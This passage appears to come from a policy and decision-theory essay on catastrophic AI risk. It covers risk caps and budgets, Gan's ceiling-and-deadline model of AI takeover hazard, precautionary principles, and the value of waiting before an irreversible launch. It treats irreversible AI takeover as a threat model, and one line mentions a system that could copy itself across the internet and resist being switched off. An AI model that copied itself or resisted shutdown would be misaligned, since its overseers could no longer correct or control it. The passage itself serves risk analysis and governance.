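A positive limit can also rule out every option. If a developer's own release has a 2% chance of ruin and holding back has a 1.5% chance because a rival is close behind, a 1% limit permits neither. The rule could require the least dangerous option whenever none meets the limit. The developer should then hold back, but this is lexical priority again, because the rule would give up any benefit for the smallest reduction in risk.

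Sharp limits also let tiny differences in risk decide how projects rank. Under a 1% limit, a project with a 1.01% chance of ruin and enormous benefits ranks below one with a 0.99% chance and trivial benefits. No assessor could reliably tell those probabilities apart. A developer just above the limit has a strong incentive to argue for a lower estimate, and one below it gets credit for further safety work only through the small improvement in expected value.

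A limit on the chance of ruin also gives odd results when the decision to release is randomised. A system with a 1.5% chance of causing ruin fails a 1% limit, but a plan to release it only if a coin lands heads has a 0.75% chance and passes. Once the coin has landed heads, the release again carries a 1.5% chance. A regulator can avoid this by applying the limit at the moment of release, but must then explain why it forbids a plan whose overall risk was acceptable.

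The most practical problem, as with Buffon's threshold, is that a developer can divide one project into many decisions. Ten steps with a 0.1% chance of ruin each would all pass a 0.1% limit, but together they carry about a 1% chance, the same as the rare-loss gamble the limit was meant to exclude. A hundred such steps carry a 9.5% chance. A limit on each system has the same weakness. A standard proposed by the Future of Life Institute would require some powerful systems to have an assessment, approved by national authorities, that bounds the risk of major harm, but the total risk would still grow with the number of systems approved.

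### Cumulative risk, budgets and penalties

If a risk of *p* recurs in each of *n* periods, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Limit per month | After 18 months | After 30 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 11% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 months. To keep the total risk over 18 months to 1%, the monthly limit must be about 0.056%. Survival over an unlimited future is possible only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If it starts at 1% a month and halves every year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 21%.

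A total budget limits the accumulated chance of ruin over a whole project or period, so dividing the work into more steps doesn't allow the developer more risk. But someone has to decide whose risk the budget covers, because three companies with budgets of 1% each can together impose a risk of almost 3%. The budget is also hard to keep to. A developer that has used it up and survived can point out that the past danger is over and that another 1% is exactly as bad as the 1% it was allowed before. If regulators accept that argument once, they have no reason to reject it the next time, and the budget becomes a per-decision limit. A total budget works only if regulators commit to it in advance, like the resolute developer that keeps to its release rule.

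The alternative to a limit is to subtract a steep but finite penalty *c* for each unit of probability of ruin and choose the option with the highest

$$E[V_a] - c\,p_a$$

With a penalty of 9,900, the developer would accept a 1% chance of losing 99 only if the gain rose from 1 to 101. At a risk of 1.01% it would require about 102, so a tiny change in probability no longer determines the decision by itself. Splitting the project barely changes the total penalty, and safety work that lowers the risk always reduces it.

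In theory, a penalty on the chance of ruin is better than a limit, and it is the same as expected utility with a larger loss assigned to ruin. But a penalty allows any risk if the promised benefit is large enough, and the developer, who usually estimates that benefit, gains from exaggerating it. A limit requires the regulator to estimate only the risk. A sensible compromise would use a penalty to choose among projects and a limit on the total chance of ruin to guard against exaggerated benefits.

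### The 1%-a-month proposal

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, makes the most explicit proposal of this kind for AI. It offers four ways to slow the development of the most capable systems. The government could pause improvements, require companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on customers and safety research, or let them use only older models for AI research. The group prefers the fourth option, which it considers the most difficult. This would cap the risk itself, for example by keeping the existential risk from each company below 1% per month.

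Third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company will impose over a coming period. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens.

The 1% comes from a worked example. The assessors think that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. They think the cap could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40% among three companies gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The monthly maximum would be higher because the early months are probably less dangerous than the later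 ones.

The average monthly risk per company depends heavily on how long the process lasts. A total risk of 40% averages 0.94% per company per month over 18 months, but only 0.57% over 30 months, which is how long the process would last if the slowdown added a year. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total would be about 60%. A monthly cap is therefore little guide to the total risk unless its duration is also stated.

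The figure also describes what the AI Futures Project thinks is achievable, rather than what would be acceptable. The group calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be much worse.

The weaknesses listed in the proposal include the risks that companies will pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. Ruin is also difficult to define. A late test, such as a billion deaths, might be met long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early test, such as whether a chief executive can still switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer. Society may pass the point of no return, and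 so enter an absorbing state, well before anyone notices.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government could keep a cap of this kind without falling too far behind a rival. Gan models a government that makes two promises. A risk ceiling limits the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline limits how much later each level of capability may arrive than it would under full-speed development.

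The model separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in operation, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. If *F* is capability, *Ḟ* its rate of increase and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard is

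$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,e^{-S}$$

where *h* is state hazard and *k* is step hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection. Adding the hazards over time gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to *S*, which protects every later model, but nobody knows how productive it is. The government must choose its rule before finding out, and a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity the government can't rule out.

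In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the scenario's central productivity, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.

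Only 30 months are available. If safety research is less than about 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The actual threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the models.

Under Gan's policy for keeping both promises, learn-then-replay, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then repeats the full-speed development path a year late. In the scenario, available computing power quadruples in a year, so capability research that would have needed half of it a year earlier needs only an eighth. The rest goes to safety research. The policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

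At that minimum of 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At the central productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% chance, compared with 75% for full-speed development. Customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. If the government could rule out any productivity below the central one, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% and leave an 8% risk of catastrophe.

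The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year of lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data, and Gan chose other inputs for illustration. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median catastrophe risks of 5% to 10%. Lowering the full-speed risk to those levels leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The thresholds depend more on whether early safety knowledge lasts. If half of it becomes useless as models advance, learn-then-replay needs slightly more than the central productivity. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys, regulators can measure hazard, and the danger ends when development does.

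The low risk comes mainly from the early safety research, because the ceiling by itself guarantees very little. A hazard held at 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. A ceiling can even increase the total risk by making development take longer. When Gan halves the productivity of safety research but adjusts the models' danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling ends with a risk of about 82%. If Gan instead leaves the models' danger unchanged, the full-speed risk rises to 94% and the same ceiling reduces it to 88%. The laboratory misses the deadline in both cases.

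Gan suggests that a budget for total hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly. Regulators who adopt a monthly ceiling should probably add such a budget. But pausing development doesn't stop the budget from running out, because state hazard continues as long as the current model operates. To stay within the total, the government might have to shut down a model already in use.

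## Precautionary principles and probabilities nobody trusts

The rare-loss gamble comes with a stated 1% chance of disaster. Nobody knows the corresponding number for an advanced AI system, and a small error in it matters a great deal. If a gamble loses 99 with probability *p* and otherwise gains 1, its expected value is

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 99 = 1 - 100p$$

The gamble's expected value is 0 if the probability of loss is 1%, −1 if it is 2%, and +0.5 if it is 0.5%. An error of one percentage point therefore changes the expected value by as much as the developer hoped to gain.

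Experts disagree by much more than that about the most advanced systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects some of their estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These people were not all estimating the same event, so averaging their answers wouldn't produce a trustworthy figure. A claim that a launch has zero expected benefit is a guess with a wide margin of error.

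### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead someone who uses them to choose between options. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because the analysts happened to overrate it, so top-ranked options are overrated more often than options in general.

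Suppose a developer is considering three release plans, each with a true 2% chance of disaster and therefore worth −1. Its analysts' estimates of that chance are correct on average but typically miss by about one percentage point. If the developer picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.15%, and the plan will look almost break-even.

Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the average amount by which the highest of three estimates overstates its option's true value, when each estimate has a standard error of 1. The overstatement is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart (the original paper gave 0.22), and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The curse is therefore strongest when the options are nearly tied, as they are in a zero-expected-benefit gamble.

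The usual remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, credits to Smith and Winkler and to a similar article published a year later. The analyst starts from what is known about similar options and moves each new estimate towards it, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. If release plans usually carry a risk of 2%, give or take a percentage point, and a new, equally imprecise estimate puts one plan's risk at 1%, the combined estimate is 1.5% and the plan is worth −0.5. This method works well for oil wells or drug trials but badly for the first system of a dangerous kind, because there is no record of similar systems to start from.

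Correcting for the curse doesn't always favour refusal. A government that bans a system because the ban had the highest estimated value has probably overestimated that value. But if refusing has a known value and releasing has an uncertain one, only the estimate for releasing can be inflated.

### Three principles with one name

Many people respond to unreliable probabilities by appealing to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because the principle has many versions, and three of them have very different implications for what a developer should do.

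The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, states should not put off cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. A developer therefore can't treat a 1% risk of such damage as zero because nobody has proved it. But the declaration doesn't help to decide whether a 1% risk is acceptable. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to regard the declaration's wording as a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before taking cost-effective measures.

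A stronger version places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists adopted it at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The encyclopedia explains that the proponent has to meet only a set standard, though critics often assume that the principle requires proof of absolute safety. Even a modest standard could be very hard for AI developers to meet. A developer would need about 300 independent releases without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of disaster in each release is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A developer releasing a new kind of system has no such record and must rely on tests, or on an understanding of how the system works. Still, having to demonstrate safety gives developers a reason to look for dangers that they might prefer not to know about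 if their products were presumed safe.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply both versions to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that states must therefore regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They would also put the burden of proof on developers, who have most of the relevant information, and withhold authorisation until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They concede that this reversal lacks sufficient international support. It would also amount to a ban on the most capable systems for now, because developers can't fully explain how their current models work.

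The third version, maximin, is to avoid the worst case. It needs some restriction because it ignores how unlikely that case is.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a restriction in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. As the encyclopedia summarises it, maximin is a reasonable rule when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
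- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A precautionary principle that applies only when probabilities are unknown doesn't cover the rare-loss gamble, because its probabilities are known. An actual launch comes closer to meeting that condition. Hardly anyone thinks experts can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 2% chance, but many people think they can tell either from a 50% chance. Stefánsson believes that decision-makers are almost never completely ignorant, since they can often judge that one outcome is more likely than another without putting a number on either.

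People disagree most about the condition that there is little to gain. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, expects "extraordinary benefits" from AI. Someone with a disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, and Bostrom's imagined lifespan of 1,400 years would matter to almost anyone. A healthy person in a rich country, with steeply diminishing returns to further wealth, might care much less. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold when an outcome is so bad that no possible gain could outweigh it. Many people would say this of extinction, but fewer would give up all future medicine to reduce its probability by one in a billion.

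A launch that could cause extinction clearly has an unacceptable possible outcome. But refusing to launch must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it may not if a careless rival launches instead.

Finally, the threat must be realistic. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". Hopster observes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree it is warranted only against realistic possibilities, so the dispute is about whether an AI catastrophe is one. The 2023 survey suggests that concern extends beyond a fringe, although opinion is weaker evidence than a demonstrated mechanism. The philosopher David Resnik would count a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example by analogy or from known causes,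 even when nobody can assign it a probability. A catastrophe from advanced AI probably meets that standard.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support refusing a launch mainly for people who think that life without the new system is good enough and that refusing would preserve it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim to have found the common core of precaution, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does.

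Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities, but it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Regret is the difference between what an agent gets and the best she could have got in the same circumstances, and the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If she takes the rare-loss gamble and loses, her regret is 99. If she refuses and it would have succeeded, her regret is 1, so by this rule she should refuse. The rule is not very cautious, though, because she should accept once the gain exceeds 99, however likely the disaster is.

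### Ellsberg's urns and a range of probabilities

Ignoring probabilities altogether wastes whatever evidence there is. A less drastic approach is to work with a range.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture of the two colours. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture. No single set of probabilities explains this. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, they must think the chance of red in the other urn is below 50%. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

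Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that permits it. The agent considers a set *C* of plausible probabilities and values each option *a* at its lowest expected utility:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(a)]$$

Suppose a gamble loses 99 with a probability somewhere between 0.1% and 3%, and otherwise gains 1. If utility is linear, its expected value lies between +0.9 and −2. An agent who judges the gamble by its lowest expected value therefore values it at −2 and prefers a sure 0. She would accept only if the gain rose from 1 to about 3.1. If further testing narrowed the probability of loss to between 0.1% and 0.9%, the lowest expected value would be +0.1 and she would accept. Under maximin, she would still refuse unless testing ruled out the disaster altogether.

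An agent who follows this rule refuses whenever the range extends above 1%. She therefore refuses any gamble whose expected value is zero on her best estimate but might be lower. But the rule can favour releasing when refusing is also risky. Suppose waiting yields +1 unless a rival causes the same disaster, which has a chance of between 0.1% and 4%. At 4%, waiting is worth −3, so releasing, at −2, is better.

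The obvious weakness is that the most pessimistic plausible estimate alone determines the decision. If the agent includes one adviser who puts the chance of disaster at 20%, the gamble's value falls to −19. A common compromise also gives some weight to the most optimistic estimate. With the range from 0.1% to 3%, the agent then refuses if the weight on the worst case is above 31%, but the rule doesn't specify what that weight should be.

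Defenders of ordinary expected utility say that the range shouldn't matter for a single choice. If the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%, the overall chance is 0.8%, and the gamble is worth +0.2. An ambiguity-averse agent values it at −0.5 and refuses. The defenders' arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the two chances are equally likely. If no evidence favours those weights over others, the average doesn't reflect the ignorance that made the agent cautious.

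*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this reason for attending to the worst case from risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known, as in Buchak's rule. The difference matters for safety research because an agent who is only ambiguity-averse should accept a favourable gamble once its probabilities are well established, whereas a risk-avoidant agent may still refuse.

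### Taleb's argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a precautionary principle they call non-naive because it applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for all other risks.

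They place small-scale nuclear power in the ordinary category because an accident does mostly local damage and scientists have studied the risks extensively. They put genetically modified crops in the precautionary category because the crops can spread and crossbreed uncontrollably. By the same test, most AI products would count as ordinary risks. Druzin and colleagues describe the danger of a system that could copy itself across the internet and resist being switched off. Such a system would be closer to the precautionary category.

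Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about a scientific model should make people more cautious. Suppose the outcomes of an activity are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ruin occurs at 5 or more below the mean. The chance of ruin is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is really 2, the chance is about 1 in 160. Greater uncertainty also makes very good outcomes more likely, but those don't help anyone who has already been ruined. The argument is strong when a model predicts that disaster is almost impossible, but weaker when the model already gives a high probability of disaster, since doubting the model may then be a reason to lower the figure.

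Their central claim is that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm. Infinite harm multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so no finite benefit can offset it. They also argue that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes a 1% chance of it no better than a 50% chance, and leaves no way to compare two options that both carry some chance. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But this record doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or a rival's AI system. Also, people could only ever have observed a record in which life survived.

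The loss also needn't be infinite. If humanity would otherwise face a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year, its expected future is about 10,000 years, and losing that would be an enormous but finite harm. The argument from repetition is sound, but like the numerical limits on ruin, it concerns the total risk and doesn't show that every individual risk is forbidden.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

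In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without assuming that any outcome is permanent. He asked how much a society should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future.

Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption. For an agent with a relative risk aversion of γ, an extra unit in the future is worth *e*^(−γ*y*) times as much as one today. If *y* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*, the average of this is

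$$E[e^{-\gamma y}] = e^{\gamma^2 s^2/2}$$

With γ = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the extra unit is worth about 1.65 units today. With *s* = 3, it is worth about 66 million. A one-in-a-million chance that *s* is 3 rather than 0.5 therefore raises the average from about 1.65 to about 67. In Weitzman's model, people learn *s* from limited data, so they can never rule out very large values. The average is then infinite, and society should pay almost anything for protection against catastrophe.

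The result depends on the value of extra consumption rising without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If extinction has a finite utility, as in Jones's model, the infinity disappears. Weitzman avoided it by capping the loss according to the value people put on their lives, but the recommended payment then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus objected that the theorem also requires very strong risk aversion, a high probability of extreme outcomes and a society that can't learn and respond in time. If refusing to develop AI also leaves some chance of extreme poverty or collapse, the infinity arises whether society develops AI or refuses.

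Outcomes that an analyst considers almost impossible can determine whether a launch breaks even. A calculation that leaves them out, or assumes a limit on how bad they could be without saying so, may therefore be worthless.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it is paralysing because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Releasing an AI system might cause a catastrophe, but withholding it might lead to deaths it would have prevented. Precautions on behalf of different parties can also conflict. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues for institutional safeguards for advanced AI systems, such as limited legal agency, because nobody can rule out that such systems matter morally. Adopting these safeguards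 could make it harder for a government to shut down a system as a precaution to protect humans.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that precautions must be proportionate. In the encyclopedia's account, this means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that one should choose the least burdensome of the acceptable precautions. To find a usable version, one decides which harm to prevent, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids this contradiction. If any conceivable threat counts, the principle also forbids withholding the system, because someone can imagine a plague that only this system would have stopped. If a threat needs specific scientific support, the imagined plague may no longer count, while the danger from the release still does. This answers the charge of paralysis unless the evidence is equally good on both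 sides. In that case, any standard strict enough to permit withholding the system also permits releasing it.

Sunstein's position is milder than his critics and followers sometimes suggest. Druzin and colleagues point out that under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, he accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign, as long as regulators choose the least costly means.

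Opponents of precaution for AI usually stress its downsides. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that it will limit innovation and undermine economic growth. McGinnis thinks that regulation aimed at preventing extinction should wait until regulators know more. Waiting is sensible if warning signs will come early enough to act on, but disastrous otherwise. Vanuatu's ambassador answered "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when faced with the same argument for waiting on climate change in 1991.

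Scher and colleagues take the opposite view from McGinnis. Their proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they concede that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. But their main argument would be just as strong if everyone knew that the chance of extinction was exactly 10%. They consider that risk unacceptable because other industries, such as nuclear power, take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

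### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, proving that a precautionary rule for choosing between options contradicts other principles most people want such a rule to satisfy. The result doesn't apply to the Rio wording or the burden of proof, since neither ranks options.

The difficulty arises, for example, if a government always prefers the safer of two plans when their chances of catastrophe differ by at least one percentage point, but accepts smaller increases in risk when the benefits are large enough.

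| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | none |
| B | 2.6% | cures one major disease |
| C | 3.2% | cures two major diseases |

The government thinks each cure is worth an extra 0.6 points of risk, so B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B. It should then think C is at least as good as A. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, so A is better under the government's precautionary rule.

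Peterson's proof assumes that some change in the chance of an ordinary outcome can exactly offset a change in the chance of a catastrophe. Steel objects that people can't find an exact offset if they can only sort evidence into rough classes such as "some" or "strong". Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, adds that a catastrophe may be a different kind of harm that ordinary benefits can't offset at all. He also argues that Peterson's framework requires the decision-maker to know every possible outcome, while precaution matters most when she doesn't.

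Stefánsson repairs the proof against the first objection by showing that the benefit only has to be large enough, as in the table. He finds the claim that no benefit could be large enough too implausible to take seriously, and gives AI research as an example of a trade-off that people already accept. He writes that most people happily support it despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. But many of those people may not believe the warnings, which weakens this evidence. He concedes that his results don't apply to unknown outcomes, but adds that nobody has yet found a precise and plausible rule for such cases.

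The government could avoid the contradiction by setting a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe instead of comparing differences. But as with a project divided into small steps, several AI systems can each pass a regulator's limit when all of them together would fail it. Stefánsson proves that this can happen even if the systems don't affect each other. To be sure of respecting its limit, the regulator would have to consider at once every system it will ever be asked to approve, which Stefánsson thinks is obviously not feasible. A budget for the total risk needs only a running tally, but the regulator still has to decide how much of it to save for systems that nobody has invented yet.

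## The risks of not building and the value of waiting

If a regulator blocks an AI launch, the system may never get built, somebody may build it later, or another company may build it now. The regulator has to work out which will happen before comparing the launch with its alternative.

Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90, so its expected value is 9 − 9 = 0. If a world without the system is worth 0 for certain, every risk-averse agent should refuse to launch. But if that world might lose 90 in some other way, with a 2% chance that launching would remove, never building the system has an expected value of −1.8. And if refusing lets a less careful company launch with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 90, refusing has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10.

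A risk-neutral agent should launch rather than never build if there is any chance of the loss without the system. A risk-averse agent needs that chance to be higher, but her caution gives her a clear reason to refuse only while refusing is the safer option. With logarithmic utility and a stock of 100, she values launching at 86.5 and never building, with its 2% chance of the loss, at 95.5. She should launch only if the chance of the loss without the system is above about 6.3%.

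People easily forget to check whether waiting is safe. The forum post *safe stasis fallacy* takes its title from Lewis Anslow's term for treating technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. Delaying nuclear power meant burning more coal because demand for energy kept growing, even though opponents of nuclear power hadn't campaigned for coal. Bostrom similarly compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

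Still, the alternative to AI may be much safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural existential risk. It puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or an average of 0.001% per year. The 1% is a judgement that nobody can check, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the true reduction would still exceed the added natural and nuclear risk. These figures cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out deaths during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

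### Background risk

Economists use the term background risk for uncertainty that a person faces whatever she decides. In 1996, Christian Gollier and John Pratt showed that for many utility functions, including the whole γ family, a background risk that averages zero or less makes a person more averse to other, independent gambles, because the losses may coincide. An agent with logarithmic utility and a stock of 200 would give up about 0.4 to avoid the rare-loss gamble. If an unrelated coin toss will also add or remove 100, she would give up about 2.7, because losing both would leave her with 1. Existing dangers can therefore be a reason to refuse a new gamble, as long as that gamble does nothing to reduce them.

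The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that background risk can also make a gamble matter less. He relies on stochastic dominance, under which the better option is at least as likely to reach every level of value. Taken alone, the rare-loss gamble can't dominate a certain 0, however large the gain, because only the gamble can lose 99. But if everything else affecting the total is also uncertain, and follows a double exponential distribution (a peaked curve with long tails) with a standard deviation of about 1,400, the gamble dominates refusal once its gain exceeds about 1.05. Anyone who prefers more value to less should then accept it, however risk-averse they are. If the standard deviation is a tenth as large, the gain must exceed about 1.7.

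Tarsney's argument doesn't support taking a gamble with exactly zero expected benefit, because an option that dominates another must also have a higher expected benefit. It also works badly for extinction, because the calculation adds the result of the launch to whatever else happens, and extinction would prevent much of that from happening. A wide range of possible futures is therefore a poor reason to ignore the risk of a launch that might kill everyone.

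### Moving faster through a dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to argue that if the present is dangerous, technological progress might be the way to safety. The chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens depends on the yearly hazard added up over all time. If technology stops advancing while the hazard is above zero, that total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. When the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, which lowers the total risk. For example, a society that faces a risk of 0.1% a year for a century before reaching safety has a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If it develops twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9%.

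Nothing so far implies that advanced technology will be safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it gives up little for safety. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and the future becomes more valuable, so it gives up more. The hazard rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their model, long-run survival has a positive probability only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption.

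Any one acceleration has only a small effect on the probability of survival. In an illustration with γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, that probability is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

The argument can fail if technologies don't all speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while the policies that contain it improve only with time, and this makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. The result can also reverse if a government doesn't spend more on safety as it grows richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the model doesn't support leaving risky technologies unregulated, since much of the benefit of growth comes from the strict regulation it eventually pays for.

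For AI, the most important exception is risk that comes with each advance. Doubling the pace of development halves the time a given set of advances takes, so if it also multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, the total hazard from those advances changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). Doubling the pace therefore doubles the total hazard when ζ = 2, leaves it unchanged when ζ = 1 and halves it when ζ = 0. A complete halt is safest whenever ζ is above 0, because the later advances never happen. Optimal safety policy can make acceleration safer at higher values of ζ, but this depends on measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory needs separately.

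The later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, goes further and tells executives that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

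An AI launch is at least partly a risky advance of this kind. Suppose it would shorten the dangerous century described above to 50 years. If the launch itself has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls from 9.5% to 5.8%. If that chance is 10%, the total risk rises to 14.4%. So the growth argument can justify a fairly safe launch, though even then a later launch might be safer. But the delay has to achieve something, because, as Gan points out, slowing down by itself only lengthens exposure to the models already in use.

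### What a delay can teach

A launch that can't be undone removes the chance to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this chance has value, using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They argued that a company shouldn't make an irreversible investment as soon as its expected profit rises above zero, because investing gives up the option to wait.

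Suppose the launch has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90, and waiting for a test reduces the payoff by 1. The developer launches only if the system passes.

| What the test does | Expected value after the test | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies every bad system | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Identifies 80% of bad systems | 9 − 0.02 × 90 = 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Reveals nothing | 0 | −1 |

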